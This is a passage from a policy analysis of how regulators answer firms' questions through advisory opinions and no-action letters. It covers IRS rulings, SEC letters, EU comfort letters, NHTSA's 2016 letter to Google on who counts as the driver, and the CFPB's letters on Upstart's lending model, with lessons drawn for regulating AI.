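Some opponents, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reject the premise of OSTP's request. EPIC argued that existing laws protect people from AI and that AI should get no "special pass" from those laws. It asked OSTP to withdraw the request, which in its view served large companies and ignored the need for new safeguards. It added that changing the rules now would punish firms that had spent money to comply with them.

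This is a better argument against waivers than against interpretation. An honest interpretation can go against the asker, and a firm that has already complied loses nothing when the regulator confirms that it had to. But EPIC's concern about whose interests count applies to advisory opinions too, because the askers choose the questions. A lender will ask whether it may use a scoring model. Rejected applicants are unlikely to know that they could ask, and the agency will hear only the lender's account. Similarly, Isserles heard only Katzenellenbogen's side of the quarrel between the printers.

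Another objection is that agencies use guidance to avoid making rules. An official quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the rules the FTC was preparing, yet the agency was also preparing a policy statement on AI and state law. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) urged the FTC to consult the public first, citing a 2017 Justice Department memorandum against using guidance as a substitute for rulemaking. TechFreedom thought consultation especially important because the Commission had only two members, both from the same party, so internal dissent was unlikely.

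The FTC did ask for comments, but an advisory opinion normally gets none, although it may affect a whole market. The FTC answers that its guidance has no legal force and only clarifies existing law. That is legally correct, but banking shows why firms find it unconvincing. Federal regulators inspect banks, so a bank can hardly ignore their guidance. The Chamber complains that their long-standing guidance on managing the risks of statistical models "acts as de facto regulation", requiring extensive paperwork even for low-risk AI tools.

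When the US consumer finance bureau proposed its own no-action letters, which it later used for the lender Upstart, three trade groups predicted that the scheme would not reduce uncertainty without important changes (Inside Mortgage Finance's *'No-Action Letter' Proposal Won't Reduce Regulatory Uncertainty* (2015)).

The objections about secrecy and favouritism are easier to judge from older schemes, because some have run for more than half a century.

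### Private tax rulings

An American taxpayer planning an unusual transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a private letter ruling on how the tax law will apply. If the taxpayer has described the facts accurately and carries out the plan as described, the IRS will normally honour the ruling. Until the 1970s the IRS issued tens of thousands of these letters a year and published only a small fraction. Large law and accounting firms kept files of the ones they obtained, so only their clients knew how the IRS read the law, a situation critics call secret law.

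One dispute from that period concerned a new technology, the electronic computer. In the 1950s nobody had settled whether a federal excise tax on certain business machines applied to it. Remington Rand and IBM were the two main American manufacturers. Remington Rand asked the IRS and received a ruling in 1955 that its computers were exempt. IBM learned of this and asked for the same treatment that July. The IRS took more than two years to refuse. It also withdrew Remington Rand's ruling, but only for the future, so for several years IBM had paid a tax on its computers that its competitor did not owe. In 1965 the Court of Claims held that the IRS could not treat the two companies so differently and that IBM should get its money back.

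The IRS may have been right that the tax covered computers, but IBM won because the agency had treated it unfairly. Later courts read the decision narrowly, so a company that never asked for its own ruling usually cannot claim the benefit of a competitor's. If the futures regulator exempted one voice agent by letter and then spent two years considering a rival's request, the rival would be in much the same position as IBM.

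Lawsuits under the freedom of information law eventually forced the IRS to release the letters. In 1976 Congress required the agency to publish them with the taxpayers' identities removed. To keep the letters from becoming a body of law, Congress also barred anyone from using or citing them as precedent, in the same provision, section 6110 of the tax code.

It only partly succeeded. Tax advisers read the letters to predict what the IRS will do. Under Treasury regulations, a taxpayer may also cite a letter issued to someone else as part of the "substantial authority" for a tax position. This can protect the taxpayer from a penalty if the position turns out to be wrong, though the tax is still due. A similar rule would be a useful compromise for AI, because it would give some protection to a firm that followed a published answer in good faith without obliging the agency to repeat a mistake.

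The number of letters fell sharply, to about a thousand a year recently. An answer usually takes about six months, and in 2024 the standard fee was $38,000, with lower fees for people on modest incomes. The fee discourages idle questions, but it also means that most questions come from taxpayers with a lot of tax at stake. The IRS also publishes a yearly list of subjects it will not rule on, many of them because the answer depends too heavily on the facts.

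When the same question keeps coming up, the IRS can publish its position in a revenue ruling, which other taxpayers may generally rely on. Some conclusions from private letters therefore become general guidance, much as conclusions from responsa became part of codes. This partly addresses ACUS's concern about inconsistent answers from different officials, though a general ruling won't exactly match any one taxpayer's facts.

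### Securities no-action letters

The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also answer questions by letter and have made the correspondence public since 1970. Typically a company's lawyers describe a plan and explain why they think it is lawful, and the staff reply with a no-action letter that often contains little reasoning. Securities lawyers still search the old letters for similar facts and advise clients accordingly, so the letters work somewhat like precedents, though nobody has to follow them.

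A dispute over the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel shows how advisory rulings can go wrong. In 1992 the SEC's staff let the company leave off its ballot a shareholder proposal to ban discrimination against gay employees. The staff added that they would treat employment policies in general as ordinary business, which companies may keep from a shareholder vote. Pension funds sued, arguing that the SEC had made a new rule without consulting the public.

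A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1995. It reasoned that a no-action letter binds nobody and so could not be the kind of rule that requires consultation. That was logical, but it meant the letter was too informal for the funds to challenge as a rule, even though companies could use it to exclude the funds' proposals. The SEC abandoned the letter's position in 1998.

The staff have already used this procedure for AI. In January 2024, Apple and Disney wanted to exclude shareholder proposals for reports on their use of AI, arguing that the subject was ordinary business. The staff disagreed and refused to support them. These letters settled what shareholders could vote on, but did not address how either company could lawfully use AI.

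An advisory office may stop answering requests even when people depend on it. The SEC staff normally receive several hundred requests about shareholder proposals in a season. In November 2025, after a long government shutdown, they announced that they would not answer most of them in the coming season, citing their workload and the large body of existing guidance. Companies had to decide for themselves and accept the risk of a lawsuit. The staff's earlier published letters made those decisions easier, which is a point in favour of publishing answers.

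### How notifications overwhelmed the European Commission

The European scheme failed instead because too many companies applied. European competition law prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, but exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm. Under a 1962 regulation, only the European Commission could grant an exemption, and a company normally had to notify the Commission of its agreement to get one. Notification also protected the company from fines while the Commission considered the case.

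These terms gave companies strong reasons to notify, because the prohibition was broad, the protection was valuable and a notification cost relatively little. By 1967 the Commission had accumulated more than 37,000 cases. It could adopt only a few formal decisions each year, so some companies waited for years.

The Commission coped by issuing block exemptions, which cleared whole categories of common agreement, and by closing most of the remaining files with "comfort letters", short administrative letters stating that it saw no grounds to act. These letters gave few reasons and did not bind national courts, so they offered a company less certainty than it had sought and were of little use to anyone else.

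The notifications also revealed little wrongdoing. In a 1999 policy paper, the Commission counted only nine decisions in 35 years that prohibited a notified agreement about which it had received no complaint. Companies in secret cartels did not notify the Commission of them. Officials spent their time reading mostly harmless agreements, which left them less time to look for harmful ones.

The EU ended the system on May 1, 2004, and companies have since had to assess their own agreements. The Commission kept a narrow power to issue guidance letters on novel or unresolved questions, but hardly used it for years. In 2020, during the pandemic, it issued a comfort letter to drug manufacturers that were cooperating to prevent shortages. It relaxed the conditions for guidance letters in 2022, and in July 2025 it issued two, one about port operators buying electric equipment together and the other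 about carmakers negotiating patent licences as a group.

An AI scheme could fail in the same way if a law used a broad term such as "high-risk" and protected anyone who asked for a ruling. Every firm with a chatbot would then have a reason to ask, including firms whose lawyers already knew the answer. The FTC's novelty test should prevent this, but it may have been used too little for anyone to tell, since the FTC lists 387 opinions, all on narrow points or older products. The fee that tax authorities charge also works, but it excludes small firms.

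### What a court will make of the answer

An advisory opinion is also less useful if a judge may later disagree with it. Until June 2024, American courts often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court then overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still consider the agency's view.

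The decision changed less for advisory letters than it may seem, because most of them never qualified for *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court had explained why in 2001, after an importer challenged a customs ruling that reclassified its day planners as bound diaries, which carried a 4 per cent tariff. The Court noted that 46 customs offices issued between 10,000 and 15,000 classification rulings a year, and thought it absurd to treat letters produced on that scale as law. Courts give a ruling less weight when the agency issues many of them or leaves them to junior officials.

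Courts give such letters a weaker kind of respect under *Skidmore v. Swift*. A judge considers how thorough the agency was, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. An opinion may then have the "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". A responsum has similar standing, since it also binds no later judge and depends on the quality of its argument. A bare no-action letter does badly on this test because it gives the judge little reasoning to assess. The FTC's changing position on Rytr would do poorly on consistency.

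TechFreedom argues that an agency's view carries more weight with courts if the agency has consulted the public. It cites a 2010 case in which an appeals court deferred to the FTC partly because the agency had taken comments, and a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court faulted the Labor Department partly because it had not. If this is right, an agency can either answer one firm quickly and accept that a court may give the letter little weight, or consult and lose the speed that made a letter attractive. It could also reserve consultation for the few questions that affect a whole industry.

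A different test applies when the agency is interpreting its own regulation, as the futures regulator would be with its registration rule. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court may still defer, but only if the rule remains ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary method of reading it. The interpretation must also be the agency's official position and draw on its expertise. A letter that binds only one division would probably not count as the agency's official position. If a customer sued the maker of the voice agent, the court could read "anyone" to include software, even if the staff's letter said otherwise.

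The agency's promise not to punish the firm can survive such a judgment, because it doesn't depend on the agency having read the law correctly. But the promise doesn't stop customers, competitors or state attorneys general from suing. Congress can extend the protection to private lawsuits, as it did in a 1947 law on wages. Under that law, an employer who relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the head of the Labor Department's wage division has a complete defence against workers' claims, even if a court later holds that the interpretation was wrong. The workers then go without the pay they were owed. A similar defence for AI firms would make the people whom the law was meant to protect bear the losses from an official's mistake.

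## Who is the driver? The US road safety regulator's letter to Google

The voice agent for futures customers is an invented case, but American road safety officials have had to answer a similar question in a real one. In November 2015, Google was developing a car with no steering wheel or pedals and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) who counted as its driver. The agency's chief counsel replied on February 4, 2016, that the driver was the self-driving system.

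NHTSA sets safety standards for new vehicles but does not approve individual models. Each manufacturer certifies that its cars comply, and the agency checks by buying and testing some of them. If a car does not comply, the manufacturer has to recall it. Google therefore needed to know what the standards meant for its design before it sold any cars.

### Google's request

The standards define a driver as the "occupant" who sits directly behind the steering controls. Nobody in Google's car would fit that description. Google (2015) suggested that NHTSA could decide that requirements mentioning a driver did not apply to a car without one. Alternatively, NHTSA could read "driver" as whatever operates the controls, which in this car was the software and its computers. Under that reading, if a standard required a warning light to be visible to the driver, the system would have to receive the same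 information electronically.

Some provisions mention the driver only to locate something, such as a door or a test dummy. Google wanted the front left seat to count as the driver's seat in these provisions, whoever sat there.

Google supported its request with the agency's earlier letters, which NHTSA keeps in a searchable public archive of 16,517 interpretations. In 1999 Toyota had asked about a hybrid car whose petrol engine started by itself while the car was in gear. The standard prohibited the starter from working in gear. NHTSA conceded that the car violated the rule if read literally, but allowed the design after considering the rule's purpose. In 1997 it had extended a standard about keys to electronic cards, telling an anonymous asker that "we must apply it as best we can to your system". It later amended both standards to match its letters, so Google could fairly argue that the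 agency usually allowed new technology by interpretation and changed the text afterwards.

### Whatever is doing the driving

NHTSA (2016) chose the second reading by elimination. Because no occupant could steer this car, none could be its driver, even one sitting behind the steering machinery. The agency therefore preferred to look for "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It added that computers had been taking over parts of the task since antilock brakes were introduced.

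This is sensible, but it barely addresses the word "occupant". The agency classed the self-driving system as a piece of equipment, and equipment does not normally occupy a car. Google's first suggestion, that the car had no driver, was at least as natural a conclusion. NHTSA did not explain why it preferred the second, that the system was the driver. It may have done so because a requirement that the driver can see behind the car would not apply if there were no driver, whereas a system that counts as the driver has to meet it.

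The agency mostly held to this reading even when Google wanted a different one. It would not treat the person in the front left seat as the driver for warning lights, because that person could not drive. But it let Google put the tyre information placard on the left side of the car, the customary "driver's side".

In his argument about AI and the courtyard, Nevins also asked whether a machine can fill a role that the law had defined for people. But he looked at the machine's capacities, and because it has no duties and cannot refuse an order, he left liability with a person. NHTSA asked only what performs the function of driving, so it gave the machine the kind of role that Nevins denied it. The two differ less in practice than in reasoning, because the manufacturer must still certify the car and recall it if it does not comply.

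### Why the agency could not interpret away the brake pedal

NHTSA applied the new reading to a standard meant to stop cars rolling away, which requires the brake "to be depressed" before the car can shift out of park. The agency agreed that this wording does not specify a human foot, so the self-driving system could apply the brake, but it wanted more information about how the system would do so.

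The main brake standard is more specific, requiring that the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA accepted that the system was the driver for this provision too, but that did not help Google because the car had no pedal and the system had no feet to operate one.

Google had made a good case against requiring a pedal. It argued that the sentence only described where to put the control in a car that a human drives. It pointed out that NHTSA had called the requirement "overly restrictive" in 2001 and had admitted adopting it for harmonisation rather than engineering need. Automatic emergency braking, which the agency was promoting, already stopped cars without a foot on the pedal.

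These are reasons to change the rule, and the agency held that it could not do that by letter. An interpretation may clarify a term or draw a finer line than the regulation does, but it may not contradict the regulation's clear language, even if the agency believes the result would be good policy. NHTSA therefore offered Google two other routes. Google could apply for an exemption, which would require it to show that its car was as safe as one that complied, or the agency could amend the standard. Both routes would test Google's claim that a pedal was unnecessary. NHTSA was not yet convinced, and in a footnote it invited Google to reconsider whether a passenger might sometimes need one.

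The agency did not apply this limit quite consistently. Another standard requires turn signals to cancel themselves "by steering wheel rotation" and to have a "manually operated control" for cancelling them. Google's car had neither a steering wheel nor a manual control. NHTSA was willing to overlook the missing wheel because the signals cancelled themselves as the agency would have intended if such cars had existed when it wrote the standard. But it treated the words about the manual control as too plain to interpret this way, although the words about the steering wheel are just as plain.

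The agency also did not discuss its letter to Toyota, which had allowed a design that a literal reading of the rules would have barred. There may be a good reason to treat the two cases differently, since Toyota's car had all the required parts and used one of them in a new way, while Google's lacked a part that the standard names. But an agency that publishes thousands of letters for others to consult should explain why an apparently helpful one does not apply.

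Google could leave out the steering wheel and the accelerator, but it had to fit a brake pedal. NHTSA confirmed to Google that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel, and it has since told Cannon that none requires an accelerator (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, 2026).

### A mistake about testing

Even where NHTSA had read a provision in Google's favour, it wrote that it could not treat a car as compliant without some way of checking. For example, the car's sensors could take the place of the driver's view in the mirrors, but NHTSA had no test for what a sensor detects. It had the same objection to most of the provisions where it accepted the system as the driver, and again suggested exemptions until it could write new tests.

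In December 2020 the agency withdrew this part of the letter. NHTSA (2020) explained that the law requires a manufacturer to take reasonable care in certifying a car, and does not require the car to fit the agency's own tests. The agency had held this view since at least the early 1970s, and manufacturers had long been free to rely on simulations or engineering analysis. In the letter to Google, it had reversed that position without acknowledging the change.

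The standard on electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, includes a test in which a machine turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern. Under the 2016 letter, a manufacturer could not certify a car without a steering wheel, however stable the car was. Under the 2020 notice, the manufacturer may show by simulation or another kind of test that such a car performs well enough. The agency kept its limit on the brake pedal because the brake standard requires the pedal as a part of the car.

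The letter had affected companies that never asked for it. NHTSA had confined its interpretations to Google's facts, and it describes all such letters as guidance without the force of law. Even so, the 2020 notice reports that some manufacturers felt unable to certify cars that the agency could not test, while others continued as before. It cites Nuro, a maker of small delivery vehicles that carry no people, which sought an exemption from parts of a rear-visibility test. In February 2020 the agency granted Nuro an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

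The notice cites no court ruling on the letter. The agency corrected its own mistake nearly five years after making it, but did not change its reading of "driver".

### Later rules avoid the question

NHTSA had told Google that it would consider updating the definition of "driver". It had an opportunity in 2022, when it amended the standards that protect people in a crash. In NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), the agency left the definition alone and gave four reasons:

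- The word appears throughout the standards, and the agency had not finished its research on the others.
- The new rule did not depend on what a driver is.
- The question would fit better in a rule that defined automated driving systems.
- The first phase of a research project had supported keeping the definition.

Some commenters wanted the definition to specify a human driver. NHTSA replied that this would be unnecessary because the definition already "clearly indicates" an occupant. That reply is hard to reconcile with the letter, in which NHTSA treated a piece of equipment as the driver of Google's car.

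The agency avoided the conflict with a new term, "manually operated driving controls", for controls that an occupant can use to steer the car or change its speed. A driver's seat is now a seat with immediate access to such controls. In a car without them, the front left seat is a passenger seat and must protect its occupant as well as the front right seat does. In 2015, Google had proposed treating both front seats this way. NHTSA's deputy administrator still described the driver as changing "from a person to a machine", according to Roads & Bridges' *NHTSA finalizes occupant safety rule for automated vehicles* (2022).

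In 2026 the agency used the new term to propose changes to several provisions that it had interpreted for Google. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) covers the display that shows which gear a car is in. The display is meant to stop people choosing the wrong gear, so the agency sees no need for it in cars that people cannot drive. NHTSA (2026) makes a similar argument about wipers and defrosters. National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) describes the proposal on tyre placards, and Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the one on brakes.

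| Provision | NHTSA's answer to Google in 2016 | Its proposal in 2026 for cars without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gear positions must be "in view of the driver" | The system is the driver, but the agency cannot test what it sees | No display required |
| A line through the driver's seat helps to define what the wipers must clear | The system has no seat, so Google cannot certify the car | Wipers become optional |
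| The tyre placard goes on the "driver's side" | By custom, this means the left side | The text refers to the left side |
| A foot control must activate the brakes | The car does not comply | No pedal required, but the same stopping distances apply |

Only the placard proposal would write the 2016 answer into the standard. For the gear display, the agency has replaced its interpretation that software could be a driver with an exception that does not mention a driver.

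NHTSA answered Google's letter in twelve weeks but took more than ten years to propose removing the pedal requirement. It was still receiving comments on the proposal in late August 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, a car without a pedal needs an exemption. Driverless taxis could spread in the meantime because the standards do not prevent automated driving in a car that keeps its manual controls. By mid-2026 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, was carrying passengers in 11 cities, according to Transport Topics.

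The brake proposal would ensure that a car can stop when its system commands it to. NHTSA says it is still developing requirements for whether the system gives that command at the right moment. In January 2025 the agency proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would submit independent assessments of their safety work, as described in NTEA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). It withdrew the programme in June 2026, the month it proposed the brake rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

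### Did the letter settle too much?

The letter is open to the criticism that one company and one government lawyer privately settled a question that concerns everyone on the road. The public learned of the answer only when the agency posted it several days later. A report in Fortune (2016) called it a major step towards winning approval for autonomous vehicles. Nobody outside Google had a chance to comment before the letter was sent, whereas the agency's 2022 rule drew 45 comments, including some from insurers, consumer groups and advocates for disabled people. One of the groups, the Center for Auto Safety, argued that cars should keep manual controls until manufacturers had proved the cars were at least as safe without them.

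Others replied that the letter had settled very little. An article on the website of Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, called the interpretation "semantics" because it did not allow anyone to put a car without a steering wheel on the road. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016), the transport secretary, Anthony Foxx, thought the interpretation significant but told reporters that manufacturers still had to prove their cars met the standards.

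The reply is persuasive about the word "driver", because that reading did not excuse Google from any braking requirement and the agency later wrote rules that did not depend on it. But the reply does not address the passage about testing, which attracted less attention. The agency concluded in 2020 that this passage had imposed "major design restrictions" on manufacturers. A public comment period might well have exposed that mistake, because manufacturers had been certifying cars under the older policy for decades and had good reason to notice the change.

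## The US consumer finance bureau's letters on Upstart's lending model

In September 2017, staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces American consumer lending law, wrote to the online lending company Upstart, promising only that they had no present plan to act against it. They carefully avoided saying what the law meant, whereas NHTSA told Google what a word in its rules meant. It was the bureau's first no-action letter, and Healy (2017) noted that the programme had by then been open for more than a year and a half.

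A partner bank makes each Upstart loan and relies on Upstart's model to decide whether to approve the applicant and at what rate. Upstart's *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017) argued that ordinary credit scores are least accurate for people with short credit histories, such as the young and recent immigrants. Upstart's model therefore also considered an applicant's school, degree and job. Upstart was a slightly odd candidate for a letter, because the bureau did not intend its letters for well-established products and banks had already made more than 80,000 loans through Upstart's platform. Upstart explained that legal uncertainty was making it hard to raise capital.

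### The doubt about discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and certain other grounds. Upstart's model did not use race. The doubt was about disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice has worse results for a protected group. A lender can defend such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory method would meet that need reasonably well.

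An applicant's school is one example. Some American universities have mostly Black students, so a lender whose model sets higher prices for their graduates will charge many Black borrowers more, even if the model has no data on race. The lender may reply that graduates of those schools default more often. It would then matter whether the lender could have predicted defaults about as well from other data.

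Upstart said these principles were clear enough, but that it did not know how to apply them to a model it expected to change, or how much testing was needed. When it applied to renew the letter, Upstart (2020) complained that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had declined to say what result would suggest a violation.

### What the staff promised in 2017

In the letter, the bureau's staff said they had "no present intention to recommend initiation of an enforcement or supervisory action" over how the Act applied to Upstart's model (CFPB, 2017). The letter was in effect for three years. In return, Upstart agreed to test the model for discrimination, share the results, and notify the bureau before new variables became eligible for use. It also promised not to claim that the bureau had endorsed its product or found it lawful. A confidential compliance plan contained the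 details.

The letter applied only to Upstart. Staff wrote that it was not an interpretation of the law and that no court or other agency should defer to it. They could revoke it at any time, for any reason.

The letter was also a poor fit for a product that kept changing. It covered the model as Upstart had described it, and the bureau could revoke the letter if any material feature changed. When Upstart announced the letter, it said the model "improves constantly" by learning from each day's loan repayments. By 2020 the company had released nine major versions in six years, or one every eight months on average. On a strict reading, the letter might have stopped describing the product within its first year.

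### Twenty-seven per cent more approvals

In 2019 the bureau published some results of the required testing in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical "traditional" one, which used only ordinary application and credit-file data and no machine learning. The bureau reported that Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants and that the average annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan, was 16 per cent lower. Upstart's renewal application includes a second year of results and gives the difference in APR in percentage points.

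| Upstart's model compared with the traditional model | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, all applicants | 27% more | 44% more |
| APR, all applicants | 3.57 points lower | 4.79 points lower |
| Approvals, credit scores of 620–660 | 95% more | 105% more |
| APR, credit scores of 620–660 | 5.42 points lower | 6.93 points lower |

These are large differences, but the bureau did not replicate the tests. Upstart had also built the traditional model itself, so the comparison could not show how the same people would have fared at an actual bank. The results combined the effects of the extra data and the machine learning, so nobody could tell from them whether asking about an applicant's school helped or did harm.

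The bureau also reported that approvals rose by 23 to 29 per cent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Similar percentage rises can still widen the gap between groups. Suppose a traditional model approves 40 of every 100 white applicants and 20 of every 100 Black applicants. If a new model raises both figures by a quarter, it approves 50 and 25. Both groups are better off, but the gap grows from 20 to 25 percentage points. The bureau reported that tests for minority, female and older applicants had found no disparities that needed further analysis under the compliance plan. But those tests compared Upstart's model with the traditional one, so they could miss a disparity that both models shared.

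Upstart then announced the main results with the words "According to the CFPB". This was accurate in that the bureau had published them, but a reader could easily have thought the bureau had also done the measuring.

### Howard and New York University

In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, tested how an applicant's school affected the cost of a loan. It compared a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, with a similar graduate of New York University. The Howard graduate would have paid almost $3,500 more on a five-year loan of $30,000, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Appendix B Examples of Discrimination* (2025). Senators wrote to Upstart's chief executive about the use of educational data.

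The comparison is good evidence that an applicant's school could considerably change the price of a loan. It is weaker evidence of unlawful discrimination, because two invented applicants cannot show how Black borrowers fared overall or whether differences in repayment justified the difference in price.

Upstart had made a general argument against this kind of test in its 2017 request. It wrote that the model always processes its variables together, so judging outcomes by one variable would not reflect the model's actual decisions. This is a fair description of the software but a weak defence, since a Howard graduate who pays more because of her school does so whether the model weighs her school alone or with other variables. In its 2020 application, Upstart maintained that its model gave historically underserved groups more approvals and lower rates than traditional models did.

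In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Center and LDF, a civil rights law organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, which would test the model and publish reports. The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants. Upstart made some, but not all, of the changes the monitor recommended. The monitorship ended in an impasse over how to assess compliance with the Act.

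This finding does not necessarily contradict the 2019 results. A model can treat Black applicants no worse than a traditional model does and still approve them less often than white applicants. The model had also changed in the meantime.

### Renewal in 2020, termination in 2022

The bureau granted a second letter on November 30, 2020, for another three years, with a firmer promise and stricter conditions than the first. Consumer Finance Monitor (2020), a law blog, reports that the bureau itself promised not to act against Upstart for discrimination under the Act, or for unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, while the letter was in force. Upstart had to look for less discriminatory versions of its model, give the bureau access to the code it used for testing, and report significant changes to the model before making them.

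The last of these conditions soon caused trouble. On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add a large number of new variables, and the bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term so that it would expire immediately. The bureau treated this as a request for termination and granted it on June 8.

Upstart said that it needed to keep its models accurate during a period of economic change, and that the bureau's priorities had changed. The change in priorities probably mattered too. A month earlier, the bureau had called its letter programme ineffective, according to the trade news site Banking Dive, so Upstart had little reason to delay its new model to keep the letter.

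In the termination order, the bureau wrote that it had "not performed the analysis necessary to conclude" whether the model violated the Act (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2022). It had never claimed to have done that analysis, but the question that prompted its first letter was still open after years of quarterly reports from Upstart.

A regulator ruling on any product that keeps changing faces a similar choice. It can make the firm wait while it reviews each significant update, or let its letter protect a model that no official has examined. It could avoid some of this by specifying the test results a new version must achieve instead of ruling on the model itself. The firm would run the tests before each release, and officials would check a sample afterwards. The 2020 letter partly did this by requiring regular tests, but the bureau still wanted to examine the changes themselves.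 The dispute between Upstart and its monitor suggests that agreeing on the tests would be the hardest part.

### From letters to circulars and back

The bureau let its policy on no-action letters lapse on September 30, 2022. According to the bankers' association ICBA (2022), which had supported the letters, the bureau said they had failed to encourage innovation that benefits consumers and had not been transparent enough.

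By then the bureau was issuing circulars, which are general statements addressed to all the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific reasons, and in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms the bureau explained that lenders must do this even if their model is too complicated to understand. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to simply tick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason was different. In August 2024 it told the Treasury Department that consumer finance law contains no exception for new technologies.

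This approach gave no lender an advantage over the others. But the two circulars were about explaining refusals, and left Upstart's question about testing unanswered. A lender can explain its refusals properly and still use a model that has a disparate impact.

In January 2025 the bureau brought the letters back. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) used Upstart as its main example of what had gone wrong. Other companies had similar models, it noted, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving its letter, and outsiders seemed to read the letter as an endorsement. Upstart's shares began trading about two weeks after the renewal. The order of events does not prove that the letter caused Upstart's success, though the company's own complaint about raising capital suggests that it helped. The new policy included these conditions:

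- The bureau would invite an applicant's competitors to apply, and would not approve a letter on any topic for a single firm.
- It would publish each application and take comments for 60 days.
- Recipients could not advertise their letters.
- A letter would last two years and end automatically if the product changed materially, unless the bureau approved an amendment.

The first two conditions would have improved the Upstart letter considerably, because rivals could have had the same protection and critics of educational data could have objected before the bureau decided. The last condition would have made matters worse for Upstart, which released a major new version of its model every eight months. The policy also acknowledged that a letter cannot bind states or private plaintiffs, which leaves lenders with a real risk. Massachusetts has obtained a $2.5 million settlement from another lender,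 Earnest, in a case that the National Consumer Law Center includes among its examples of discrimination.

The policy lasted four months, barely long enough for the bureau to consider one application. On May 12, 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew it in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), together with both circulars on refusals and many other documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* counts nearly 70. The bureau said that it would keep guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back enforcement anyway. It saw no need to protect firms that had relied on the guidance, because firms understand that guidance is generally not binding. These reasons fit the circulars better than the letters, which firms had sought because they reduced a burden. The bureau left open the possibility of reissuing some of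 the documents.

Late in 2025 the bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its regulation under the Act. The National Consumer Association of Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) called this a reversal of five decades of agency interpretation. The change would make Upstart's question moot at the bureau by removing the standard it concerned. A final rule amending the regulation followed on April 22, 2026. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the bureau's enforcement against lending discrimination. In June the bureau withdrew a 2020 advisory on special credit programmes for underserved communities, calling it "now outdated" because of the new rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

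### What a second lender could have learned

A credit union that wanted to use applicants' fields of study in 2018 could have learned from Upstart's letter and published request that the bureau's staff were willing to tolerate educational data if the lender tested for discrimination. It could also have copied the idea of running applicants through a traditional model for comparison.

The credit union could not have learned what result counted as a pass, because the compliance plan was confidential. It also could not have learned whether using a field of study was lawful, because the staff had taken no position even on Upstart's variables. Isserles had given his reason, that a price cut resembles a mill at the mouth of an alley, so his readers could argue about whether the comparison holds. The credit union would have had no reasoning to apply to its own case, and no protection if it guessed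 wrong.

The public reports by the monitor, Relman Colfax, would have been more useful to a second lender. The first summarises the legal principles and the usual methods of testing for discrimination, and the second describes how the monitor reviewed the model's variables. No regulator had approved these methods, and Upstart did not accept all of the monitor's conclusions, but the lender could at least have followed the argument and decided which side was more convincing.

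## Britain's joint advice service for AI firms

In April 2024 four British regulators launched the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that was more open than the scheme that produced Upstart's letters. The Hub gave firms free advice on questions that concerned more than one regulator, then published anonymised answers for other firms to consult.

The four regulators work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Ofcom oversees telecoms, broadcasting and online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial services. Britain has no general AI statute, so the Hub explained how other laws apply to AI. South Korea's help desk, by contrast, answers questions about a law written for AI.

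### From question to published answer

The DRCF's *AI and Digital Hub*, the web page that invited applications, listed four conditions. The product had to use AI or be largely digital, involve a new or adapted way of doing something, and benefit consumers, businesses or the British economy. The question also had to concern at least two of the four regulators. The voice agent for futures customers would probably have qualified, because it raises questions about both financial regulation and personal data.

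Asking the service for advice carried some risk. According to the DRCF's FAQ, the regulators would warn a firm if its plans seemed unlawful, but they could also pass their concerns to colleagues and take enforcement action later. A cautious lawyer might have advised against applying, for much the same reason that firms may avoid writing to the FTC.

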